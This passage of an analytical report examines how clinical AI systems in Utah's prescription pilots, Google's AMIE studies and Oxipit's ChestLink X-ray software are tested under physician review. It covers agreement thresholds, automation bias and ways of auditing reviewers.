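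In a hypothetical case, a 31-year-old woman sends Nolla photographs of red bumps on her cheeks. The system grades them as moderate acne and selects tretinoin, but she has rosacea, which tretinoin can irritate. Both reviewing physicians see the same photographs and answers and accept the prescription. The case counts as an agreement even though the system and both physicians were wrong.

Dermatologists could look for such errors by examining a random sample of patients in person, without knowing the system's diagnosis. Examining even 50 of the first 500 patients would show whether misdiagnosis was common, though not whether it was rare enough for unsupervised use.

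The review also can't show whether the treatment helped, because acne creams usually take weeks to work and the physicians record their agreement before then. Nolla may later renew prescriptions its own system started. An earlier prescription exists by then, but it comes from the same system. If nobody re-examines Dana's diagnosis, the renewal could repeat the original mistake.

The low risk of the drugs partly compensates for the harder task. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay. Needless escalations also do less harm, because most people with untreated acne can wait for an appointment, while a patient who runs out of an antidepressant may become ill within days. Seeing a dermatologist does cost more, typically $150 to $300 a visit, compared with about $5 a month for Nolla's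 app, before the cost of any medicine.

These differences make a 95% threshold easier to defend for acne creams than for psychiatric drugs. Good results with acne would also be poor evidence for letting AI start patients on blood pressure tablets, where a wrong first choice could cause a fall or damage the kidneys. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, opposes AI practising alone even in low-risk cases. He told the Los Angeles Times that such tools would have to meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he doubts they can. Nolla's pilot could test whether he is right if the state measured diagnoses and outcomes as well as agreement.

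### August AI and the lessons from Doctronic

August AI's system does almost the same job as Doctronic's, with similar checks on identity and pharmacy records and the same limits on supply and dose. It also screens for suicidal thoughts and gaps in treatment.

In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the Office's director, Zach Boyd, described what the state had changed since its first renewal pilot. Outside evaluators will vet the programme, the system will connect better with electronic health records, and the company will be held more accountable. The state also has a new formula for scoring the risk of each drug.

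The formula addresses a problem that Utah had handled one drug at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now names two drugs that it removed from Doctronic's formulary, which confirms the number reported in the press. They are flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines. Scoring drugs before launch should be safer than waiting for a board member to notice an unsuitable one on a published list, provided the formula gives enough weight to rare but sudden harm. Boyd did not give details of the formula.

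If August AI's system can retrieve laboratory results, its physicians should need to ask for missing information less often than Doctronic's did. The state could test this by comparing the two pilots on the drugs that both formularies include, using the same definition of agreement.

### Exercise plans and hospital systems

Expect Fitness's system reads a patient's answers to a questionnaire, assigns a standard diagnosis code and drafts a home exercise plan. Boyd told KPCW that this would let a small number of remote physical therapists help more patients. The system doesn't prescribe drugs, but it does make a diagnosis without an examination. A therapist could approve reasonable exercises for pelvic pain and miss that the pain comes from an infection. The review should therefore cover the diagnosis as well as the plan.

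The agreements with Intermountain and University of Utah Health are at an earlier stage. They cover data privacy and AI management, and allow the hospitals to test tools and report their findings. Officials have not announced a clinical task, so the hospitals have no phases or thresholds yet. Utah's other agreements each cover one specified product and a defined set of tasks, and each hospital tool will probably need similar terms.

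These later tests may matter more than the company pilots. Margaret Busse, head of the Utah Department of Commerce, expects most patients in the state to encounter the tools through the two hospital systems. Hospitals also hold fuller records and see many patients again, so they could measure whether people got better, while a renewal company may see only whether a physician agreed. But hospitals have their own reason to want less review, since Intermountain's chief strategy officer, Dan Liljenquist, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035.

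The hospitals' involvement raises a question about the independence of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group. The state lists two University of Utah academics and an Intermountain researcher as members, alongside Michelle Mello of Stanford, a critic of the Doctronic pilot. Members should recuse themselves when the state considers a tool from their own employer.

### Who sets the thresholds now

A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the field must approve them. The Office can test a demonstration version, including by trying to make it fail, before it negotiates terms and signs an agreement with the company. Outside clinicians and the licensing board's AI working group comment on the proposal, and most applicants revise it several times.

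This gives physicians more influence than they had over Doctronic. Alan Smith, the board's chair, described that experience to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as being told "no, you don't have a say in it". The board played a larger part in Nolla's approval but still has no veto. The Office and the Division of Professional Licensing decide whether a pilot goes ahead, and the Office can end it at any time.

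Each test is also limited to three years, including extensions, after which the ordinary rules apply again in full, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. A company could complete every stage and still have to stop, unless Utah had created a permanent way to authorise its system.

### Four models for permanent permission

The State of Utah set out four "long-term regulatory hypotheses" in slides for the licensing board and asked for help evaluating them. It described each in only a phrase or two, so the last two columns of this table are partly inferred from how similar arrangements work elsewhere in medicine.

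| Model | What the state proposed | Who would probably set the threshold | Who could probably withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | The physician, within state rules | The physician, or the state |
| Physician licensure | FDA-evaluated training, a state-monitored "digital residency", then continuing enforcement | The state, after the FDA's evaluation | The Division of Professional Licensing |
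| Clinical-trial framework | Evidence from structured, monitored trials | The investigators, with approval from an ethics committee | The ethics committee, a safety monitoring board or a regulator |
| Lifecycle management | Monitoring for harm, bias and declining performance throughout a model's life | Not specified | Not specified |

Collaborative practice would change the least, because the physician named on each Nolla or August AI prescription already plays something like this role. A physician who knows the patients can set sensible limits and stop using a system that performs badly, but thresholds could differ between clinics. The safeguard is also weaker when the physician works for the company that sells the system.

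The licensure model fits staged deployment most closely. A medical resident treats patients under supervision before practising alone, and an AI system in a digital residency would have its work checked in a similar way. The system would have to meet the agreement threshold to complete the residency.

The comparison with doctors no longer holds after graduation, because a software update can change how a system behaves across all its patients overnight. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version, and any major change would require a new, perhaps shorter, residency. Enforcement would also have to be faster than it is for doctors, since a careless doctor endangers one practice, but a fault in a widely used system could reach thousands of patients before an investigation finished.

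TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, has argued in *Health Affairs* that AI needs a licensure framework. His proposal belongs with this second model. A licence gives a public body the power to set the entry standard and withdraw permission, which a private arrangement between a company and its own physician does not. Licensing doesn't settle what the entry standard should measure, and an agreement rate would have the same weaknesses in a licence as in a pilot.

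Of the four models, a clinical trial is the best way to find out whether patients benefit. Investigators could compare people who use the system with people who receive ordinary care, and decide beforehand what level of harm would stop the trial. This would supply the evidence that participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop wanted. Any of the four models could adopt those participants' outcome benchmarks, but only a trial necessarily includes a comparison with ordinary care. But a trial ends, and another body must then decide who may use the system and watch for new problems.

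Lifecycle management would monitor a clinical AI system after it enters use, looking for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, drugs or medical practice change. By itself, it does not test whether a system is ready to enter use, and monitoring has little effect unless somebody has the authority to act on a bad result.

The four models would work better together. A trial could supply the evidence for a licence, physicians could supervise the residency, and continued monitoring could determine whether the licence stayed valid. Utah's pilots already use a named physician, staged review and regular reporting, but they lack a comparison group, which is their largest gap.

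### Draft laws that would shift control

Legislators and advocacy groups are drafting permanent rules, and some of these rules would move power away from doctors. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill that state legislators can copy, would license the company operating the AI system. The bill counts a failure to escalate care as an adverse event even if it only creates a serious risk of harm. That would be useful in a staged trial, because the company would have to count a missed warning sign that put a patient at serious risk, even if the patient was not injured.

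The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in medicine. Its stated aim is to stop professions from protecting their own territory. Doctors have a financial interest in these decisions, but so do AI companies, and the requirement would make only restrictions harder to pass. If the supermajority were two-thirds, five votes on a nine-member board would not be enough to bring back physician review after a series of errors.

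A bill in the Iowa Legislature describes a board for "autonomous medical practice" with one physician and four at-large members, whose expertise could be in fields such as AI, hospital administration or patient safety. Technical members may be better at spotting an untested update, while clinicians may be better at judging whether a missed symptom was dangerous. A board that sets agreement thresholds needs both kinds of expertise, and a single physician provides little of the clinical kind.

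### The FDA's position

The FDA appears to be leaving the pilots alone without having authorised them. In its last reported position, which the Associated Press described in July 2026, the agency signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements affect only state rules, leave the FDA's authority over medical software intact and involve coordination with federal partners. The office does not claim that the FDA has cleared any of the systems.

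Holland & Knight makes the same distinction, listing the federal prescription requirement and the FDA's jurisdiction over medical devices among the limits on the pilots. The FDA could end its restraint after a change of leadership or a serious injury.

Nolla's pilot is harder to reconcile with this position than the renewal pilots are. A renewal at least follows a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Once Nolla leaves its first phase, new prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though, as Wenus acknowledges, no person writes them. Sara Gerke's objection to Doctronic, that federal law requires a human prescriber, would then apply more strongly to Nolla.

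Utah's licensure model would require the FDA to evaluate a system's training before the residency began, which is much more than restraint. Holland & Knight report that the FDA and Medicare's administrators are instead gathering evidence through new payment programmes, which largely do not settle who may deliver care and under what supervision.

State senator Kirk Cullimore, whose bill created the Office, told KPCW that officials had discussed a similar federal programme with people in Washington, and Busse wants other states to recognise Utah's validations. Companies would then not have to repeat the same tests in every state. But Utah's thresholds would also apply to patients whose own regulators had no part in setting them, so those regulators would need the full results, including the false approvals, before accepting Utah's validation.

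## Google's AMIE: physicians reviewing an AI consultation

Utah's prescription pilots all begin with physicians checking the AI system's decisions before they take effect, which assumes that the physicians will notice its mistakes. Google has run two studies that help test this assumption. Both used the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses and treatment. In the first, actors played the patients, and a physician had to approve AMIE's advice before it reached them. In the second, physicians watched AMIE talk to real patients in Boston and could stop the conversation.

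### Advice that waits for a physician

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version that asks about symptoms and medical history but must not offer a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate program screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains such advice. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities at that point.

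After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full conversation, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is pre-issuance review, but it covers a much larger decision than a prescription renewal.

The test used 60 invented cases. For each case, an actor had separate text consultations with g-AMIE, a primary care physician early in their career, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote the same types of documents. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or AI had written them, and 19 other physicians judged the results.

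| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

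These figures don't show that g-AMIE would outperform clinicians in a real practice. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, in which they could not examine the patient or say what they thought. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Google AI model behind g-AMIE, also graded the diagnoses against the answers written for each case. All the authors work for Google or its parent company. The study is more useful as evidence about the reviewing physicians.

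### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, but they often edited it first. In 55% of cases, they saw no clinically significant reason to change it. The agreement rate is therefore 93% or 55%, depending on whether an edited approval counts as agreement. The reviewers saw a significant reason to edit g-AMIE's plan in half the cases, and their edits often added a test or directed the patient to more urgent care.

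According to the independent judges, however, the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' drafts helped more often, in 17–20% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of this, because a good draft has more room to get worse.

The reviewers did improve g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, and they consistently corrected details it had invented or got wrong. Such errors can affect the diagnosis, as in one case where g-AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

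The judges also thought that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The judges may sometimes have been wrong, or had a different idea of what the message was for. Even so, this is a serious problem for any gate that treats one physician's verdict as correct, because the physician may approve a bad draft, or disagree with a good one and make it worse.

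Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. This estimate is rough because the two times come from separate studies. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's drafts than on those written by humans, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. Those interviewed afterwards found the editing mentally demanding. To save more time, a clinic would have to ask its physicians to read less carefully or skip some cases.

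### Live supervision at Beth Israel Deaconess

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care.

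This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor. No physician approved its replies first. The safeguard was live supervision, in which a clinician watches the AI system at work and can interrupt it. One of seven internal medicine physicians followed each conversation on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and had to stop it in any of four situations:

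- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or somebody else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The supervisor then spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to check that the supervision was working, then continued without changes.

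The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. They made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The team also switched to a faster underlying model halfway through, so each version had only about 50 conversations, and the upper limit for either one is about 6%. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise someone who did. Patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to test or mislead the chatbot.

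Live supervision can prevent harm that a later review would only discover, but it occupies one physician for every conversation. It therefore suits a first trial much better than routine care. Vedadi and colleagues designed their delayed review partly so that physicians would not have to supervise each conversation live.

The Boston study also shows that a planned check can fail for ordinary reasons. Clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before seeing the patients, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported having had no chance to read them. Staff had to process and email each transcript, and some clinicians disliked preparing for the same patient twice.

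### AMIE's diagnoses against the clinicians'

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and was the first suggestion for 55.

The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 patients, no test confirmed it, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the clinician who saw the patient may have read AMIE's list. If that list led a clinician to a wrong diagnosis that no later test contradicted, the study would have counted AMIE as correct. AMIE scored somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simpler complaints among the 52 could also explain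 it.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians, without being told which were which. Three physicians rated each case, and the table shows the median rating.

| | Clinician better | Equal | AMIE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

The ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the appropriateness and safety of their plans. With 98 patients, this doesn't rule out a real difference. Two of AMIE's plans received an unfavourable rating for safety, while none of the clinicians' plans did. The clinicians' plans were also significantly more practical and cost-effective.

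The clinicians could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had only the chat. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either would have done alone.

### Is a reviewer who has seen the answer independent?

Automation bias could make a physician's review less independent than it looks. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial to measure this bias. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

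The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot did not fully protect physicians from its errors. It doesn't show how many physicians abandoned a correct answer, because the group with flawed suggestions also missed the help that good suggestions gave the other group.

To count abandoned answers, researchers have to know what each physician thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians recorded an answer, saw the AI system's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

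Despite the average improvement, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a cited source seemed to support the AI system's wrong one. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, and kept it in 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. A bad decision may therefore be harder to catch when an AI system writes a well-sourced justification for it than when the system gives no reasons.

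A good early record can have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Staged deployment also begins by giving reviewers evidence that a system is reliable, so they may become less watchful before its rare errors appear.

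Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In a lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made harmful errors by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations.

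These figures are low partly because the denominator includes all the cases where the AI system was right. The lung system was wrong in only 120 observations, so the 12 errors are about one in ten of its mistakes. The pathologists could also check each suggestion against the tissue image. A physician reviewing a chat has no patient to examine, which probably makes deference more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI answer is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong answers.

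### How deference raises the agreement rate

Suppose that physicians deciding alone would object to 5% of a system's approvals. After seeing that the system has approved a case, they drop some of these objections. If b is the share they drop, then:

observed disagreement = 5% × (1 − b)

The next table applies this to Legion Health's first gate, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. For simplicity, it treats all 250 as approvals.

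| Share of objections dropped | Observed agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | Under 1% |
| One-third | 96.7% | 8% |
| Two-thirds | 98.3% | 60% |

The system makes the same mistakes in every row. Two-thirds is high, but close to the 15 in 23 that Chanda and colleagues found for wrong answers with apparently supportive sources. Reviewers who work for the company, as Doctronic's do, have a further reason not to pursue an objection.

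In the dermatology study, physicians agreed with the AI system in at most 70% of the 736 decisions before seeing its answers, and in at least 78% afterwards. Most of this increase came from physicians correcting their own mistakes. But agreement also rose when they gave up a correct answer, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between the two.

### Recording the reviewer's decision first

One remedy is to hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer. A physician reviewing Ruth's lisinopril renewal would read her remark about swollen lips, record "stop" or "approve", and only then learn that the system had approved it. The first answer would be the one used for the gate. The physician could still change the decision afterwards, so the patient would keep any benefit from the system's advice.

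The evidence suggests that having physicians record an answer before they see the AI's reveals deference but does not prevent it. Physicians in the dermatology and tumour-cell studies recorded an answer first, and some still abandoned a correct one. Recording first may not reduce accuracy much, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

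To use this method in a prescription pilot, the files that physicians review would have to include escalated requests as well as approved renewals. Physicians who saw only approvals would know the system's answer even if the screen hid it. They would also have to read the whole conversation instead of checking a finished summary, which would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

Showing reviewers more of the system's reasoning is a less promising remedy. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations, and another study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement but themselves contained errors. The system's confidence is also an unreliable guide. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during its conversations whether or not its diagnosis was right.

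### Blinded second readings

Reviewers in the g-AMIE study saw each draft without knowing who had written it, whereas the second physician in the blinded reading suggested earlier for Doctronic's files would see no earlier decision. Hiding the author removes prejudice for or against AI, but a plausible draft can still influence the reviewer.

The g-AMIE study shows why a second reading is worthwhile. The reviewers' high acceptance rate did not reveal that many of their edits were unhelpful. This became clear only when other physicians judged the drafts before and after editing, with the intended diagnosis and next steps for comparison.

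Even hiding the author from the raters is difficult. In the Boston study, the team cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length and used an AI model to rewrite all the plans in the same format. The raters offered a guess about the author in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance, although Brodeur and colleagues present the result as a sign that the blinding worked. The rewriting could also change the content. In a check of 30 cases, reviewers flagged three clinically significant changes to AMIE's output and none to the clinicians'.

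Blinded review is easier for prescription renewals, because the second physician needs only the patient's answers and records. If the first reviewers object to 2% of renewals and the blinded physicians object to 6% of the same files, the state should not rely on the 2% figure.

### Planted errors

A blinded reading shows how often physicians disagree, but not who is right. Planted errors, such as the invented dangerous requests suggested earlier for Doctronic, provide a known answer to check their judgments against.

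The ChatGPT and mammogram experiments both used this method and detected failures that would have counted as successes in an ordinary agreement rate. They are good evidence that planted errors can measure a reviewer's attention, but weaker evidence of how physicians behave in a working clinic, where they have not been told they are in an experiment and mistakes are much rarer. In the mammogram study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, so readers had many more chances to become suspicious than a physician who sees one dangerous renewal a week.

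Planted cases therefore have to be uncommon and realistic, and the software must stop any that a reviewer approves from reaching a pharmacy. Because they are uncommon, results for one physician will be imprecise. A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 has a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. Pooling several reviewers' results would give a more precise estimate for the whole pilot.

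The catch rate can also be used to correct the agreement rate. If physicians object to 1.7% of real approvals but catch only a third of the planted errors, fully attentive physicians would probably object to about 5%. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. A system's reported agreement rate of 98.3% would then drop to about 95%, and the system would fail Legion's first threshold.

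## ChestLink: from retrospective audit to unsupervised reports on normal chest X-rays

In Google's two studies, a physician read every draft or watched every conversation. ChestLink, a program made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, handles some chest X-rays without a doctor. It issues the final report itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it sends every other X-ray to a radiologist.

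In 2022, ChestLink received a CE mark as a Class IIb medical device, which certifies that it complies with European Union law. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes ChestLink as the first approved imaging program to make diagnoses on its own. The mark allows hospitals in 32 European countries to buy it, but national law can require a doctor to sign each report.

### Which X-rays it reports

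ChestLink issues reports only for back-to-front X-rays of standing adults, so images of patients too ill to stand go to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that radiologists often disagree about faint shadows, so the company limited the program to images that any radiologist would call normal. Most of the doubtful images it leaves to radiologists also turn out to be normal. Oxipit accepts many unnecessary referrals to avoid reporting a few abnormal images as normal.

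*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a test of a competing product, shows one simple way to make this decision. The product scores each image from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities, and the researchers calculated:

normality score = 100 − highest abnormality score

Suppose an image scores 7 for fluid around the lung and less for everything else, giving it a normality score of 93. The program would clear the image if the cut-off were 90 but leave it for a radiologist to read if the cut-off were 95. ChestLink may calculate its confidence differently, but changing the cut-off has the same effect.

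### What a lower cut-off costs

A 2024 Danish study tested another company's tool at several cut-offs on X-rays from 1,961 adults. Healthcare in Europe reports that expert readers found something remarkable in 1,231 images and nothing remarkable in the other 730. The next table applies the percentages reported by Physician's Weekly to these totals. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the tool holds back for a radiologist.

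| Sensitivity | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images cleared by mistake | Share of cleared images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 6.1% |

Moving from the strictest cut-off to the middle one clears 165 more normal images and misses 11 more abnormal ones, or 15 normal images cleared for each extra miss. Moving from the middle cut-off to the loosest clears only about three for each extra miss. If a radiologist spends three to four minutes on an image, this second change would save between two and three hours of work, while 13 more patients would receive a wrong report.

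When the researchers set the tool to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports, which was 87.2%, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thought this was probably because radiologists also consider the patient's clinical situation. He concluded that an automated system has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

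Oxipit's ordinary detection product, ChestEye, shows why a standard "no findings" label is not strict enough. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, ChestEye gave that label to 93 of 263 abnormal images, or 35%. Because most patients in the study were healthy, only 8.5% of the images with the label were abnormal, even though the program detected disease poorly.

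### The Danish test of ChestLink

Plesner, Müller and colleagues had already tested ChestLink itself in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (*Radiology*, 2023). They used X-rays from 1,529 patients in emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three specialist chest radiologists provided the reference standard, the judgement that a study treats as correct. They classified 1,100 images as abnormal, including 617 with a critical abnormality, and 429 as normal.

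| | ChestLink | Original radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Sensitivity for critical abnormalities | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

The totals for the original reports are smaller because the researchers excluded reports with too little information.

ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, or 28%, a share Oxipit (2024) calls the "normal reporting fraction". Most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, so those 120 images were only 7.8% of the total. ChestLink cleared a larger share of outpatient images, 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Oxipit claims that ChestLink can automate 15–40% of daily reporting. That range is too high for hospitals like these, although a primary care clinic with healthier patients might reach the lower end.

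The sensitivity also makes ChestLink's reports look more accurate than they would be. ChestLink would have declared 130 images normal, 120 correctly and 10 incorrectly, so about 8% of its reports would have been wrong (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%).

Many of those errors may have been harmless. The panel counted an image as abnormal even if it showed only a minor finding, and only one of the ten images had a critical abnormality. AuntMinnie quotes Plesner as saying that his team could not find a major mistake by the program on any X-ray, which is hard to reconcile with that one critical image. Oxipit (2026) now advertises 99.9% sensitivity, which would mean missing one abnormal image in 1,000, compared with about nine in 1,000 in the Danish study.

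### Three stages at each hospital

Before a hospital that buys ChestLink switches on unsupervised reporting, Oxipit runs the program on the hospital's archive, which may cover a couple of years of X-rays and reports. This retrospective audit estimates how many images ChestLink could clear there. Oxipit and the hospital also examine individual cases in which the program marked an image as normal but the old report did not.

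ChestLink then processes new X-rays while radiologists continue to report all of them. Oxipit has described this stage in two ways. In its 2022 announcement, radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff validate ChestLink's reports, which is pre-issuance review. On a later product page, the program works in the background while staff compare its results with the radiologists' reports, which is closer to shadow running. Automation bias could raise the agreement rate under the first method but not under the second.

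In the final stage, ChestLink issues reports without a radiologist. Oxipit says that a site can reach this stage only after completing the earlier ones, but gives no agreement rate, maximum number of misses or minimum number of images required to pass them. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, writes in its *Q&A* (2026) that autonomous AI handles cases when "strict safety criteria are met", but doesn't list the criteria.

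A hospital could set its own limit on missed abnormalities before the audit begins. If it wants 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared images contains a clinically significant abnormality, it would need about 3,000 cleared images with no such miss. At the Danish rate of clearance, it would have to audit about 35,000 X-rays to get that many. Most hospitals would take far fewer in a few weeks, which is a good reason to start with the archive.

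Another advantage of the archive is that the hospital already knows what happened to many of the patients. If ChestLink clears an image from a patient who was diagnosed with lung cancer six months later, doctors can look again and judge whether the tumour was visible. But old images can differ from those a hospital takes today, as the Toronto kidney model showed, so the second stage is still necessary.

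### Birmingham and Leiden

Kale, Vadera and colleagues (2025) carried out such an audit at University Hospital Birmingham, in England, and reported it in *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*. Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the work, said in an interview on Oxipit's website (*Dr. Aditya Kale*) that his team had collected nearly 200,000 X-rays from 2018, of which 140,000 were suitable for ChestLink. The program cleared just under 15,000, which would have reduced the reporting workload by 10.5%.

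Kale said that ChestLink disagreed with the original reports in 4% of cases, and that this fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed them. He described the remaining 1% as abnormal cases that ChestLink missed. That would be about 150 wrong reports in the year if he meant 1% of the cleared images, or more than 700 if he meant 1% of all the abnormal images. The first reading is more likely, because interim results from the same hospital also showed disagreement in about 4% of cleared images.

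Even after these results, Kale thought full deployment might be "a step too far". He wanted a period of shadow running first, along with interviews in the radiology department. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a later silent trial of a competing product at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites.

Leiden University Medical Centre, in the Netherlands, has gone further with ChestLink. According to a case study published by Oxipit, the hospital tested the software on about 20,000 old and new X-rays and found that it could report 15–20% of them with 99.9% sensitivity. The hospital takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, and each takes a doctor three to four minutes. At that rate, unsupervised reporting would save about 35 to 80 minutes a day. Leiden is also studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let ChestLink report many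 more images, which is the trade-off shown in the first table.

Leiden has not moved to unsupervised reporting. The case study attributes this to Dutch law and the European AI Act, which it says require a physician to validate a diagnosis before it is passed on. Oxipit had expected fully autonomous clinical use to begin in early 2023. Sectra's current product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, says ChestLink signs off normal images without a radiologist and suits sites that already run a "semi-autonomous workflow". It doesn't name a hospital that uses ChestLink this way, and no results from unsupervised use appear to be public.

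### Agreement with the old report or with experts?

A hospital can check ChestLink against the radiologist's original report or ask experts to read the images again. The original report costs nothing extra and reflects ordinary practice, but it can be wrong. The Danish panel found that such reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal images.

In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 9,579 primary care X-rays from Oulu, Finland, and it cleared 1,701 of them. When the original report described an abnormality in a cleared image, two radiologists reread the image and reached a consensus. The next table compares these results with the interim Birmingham figures from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

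| | Images cleared | Original report disagreed | Still an error after review |
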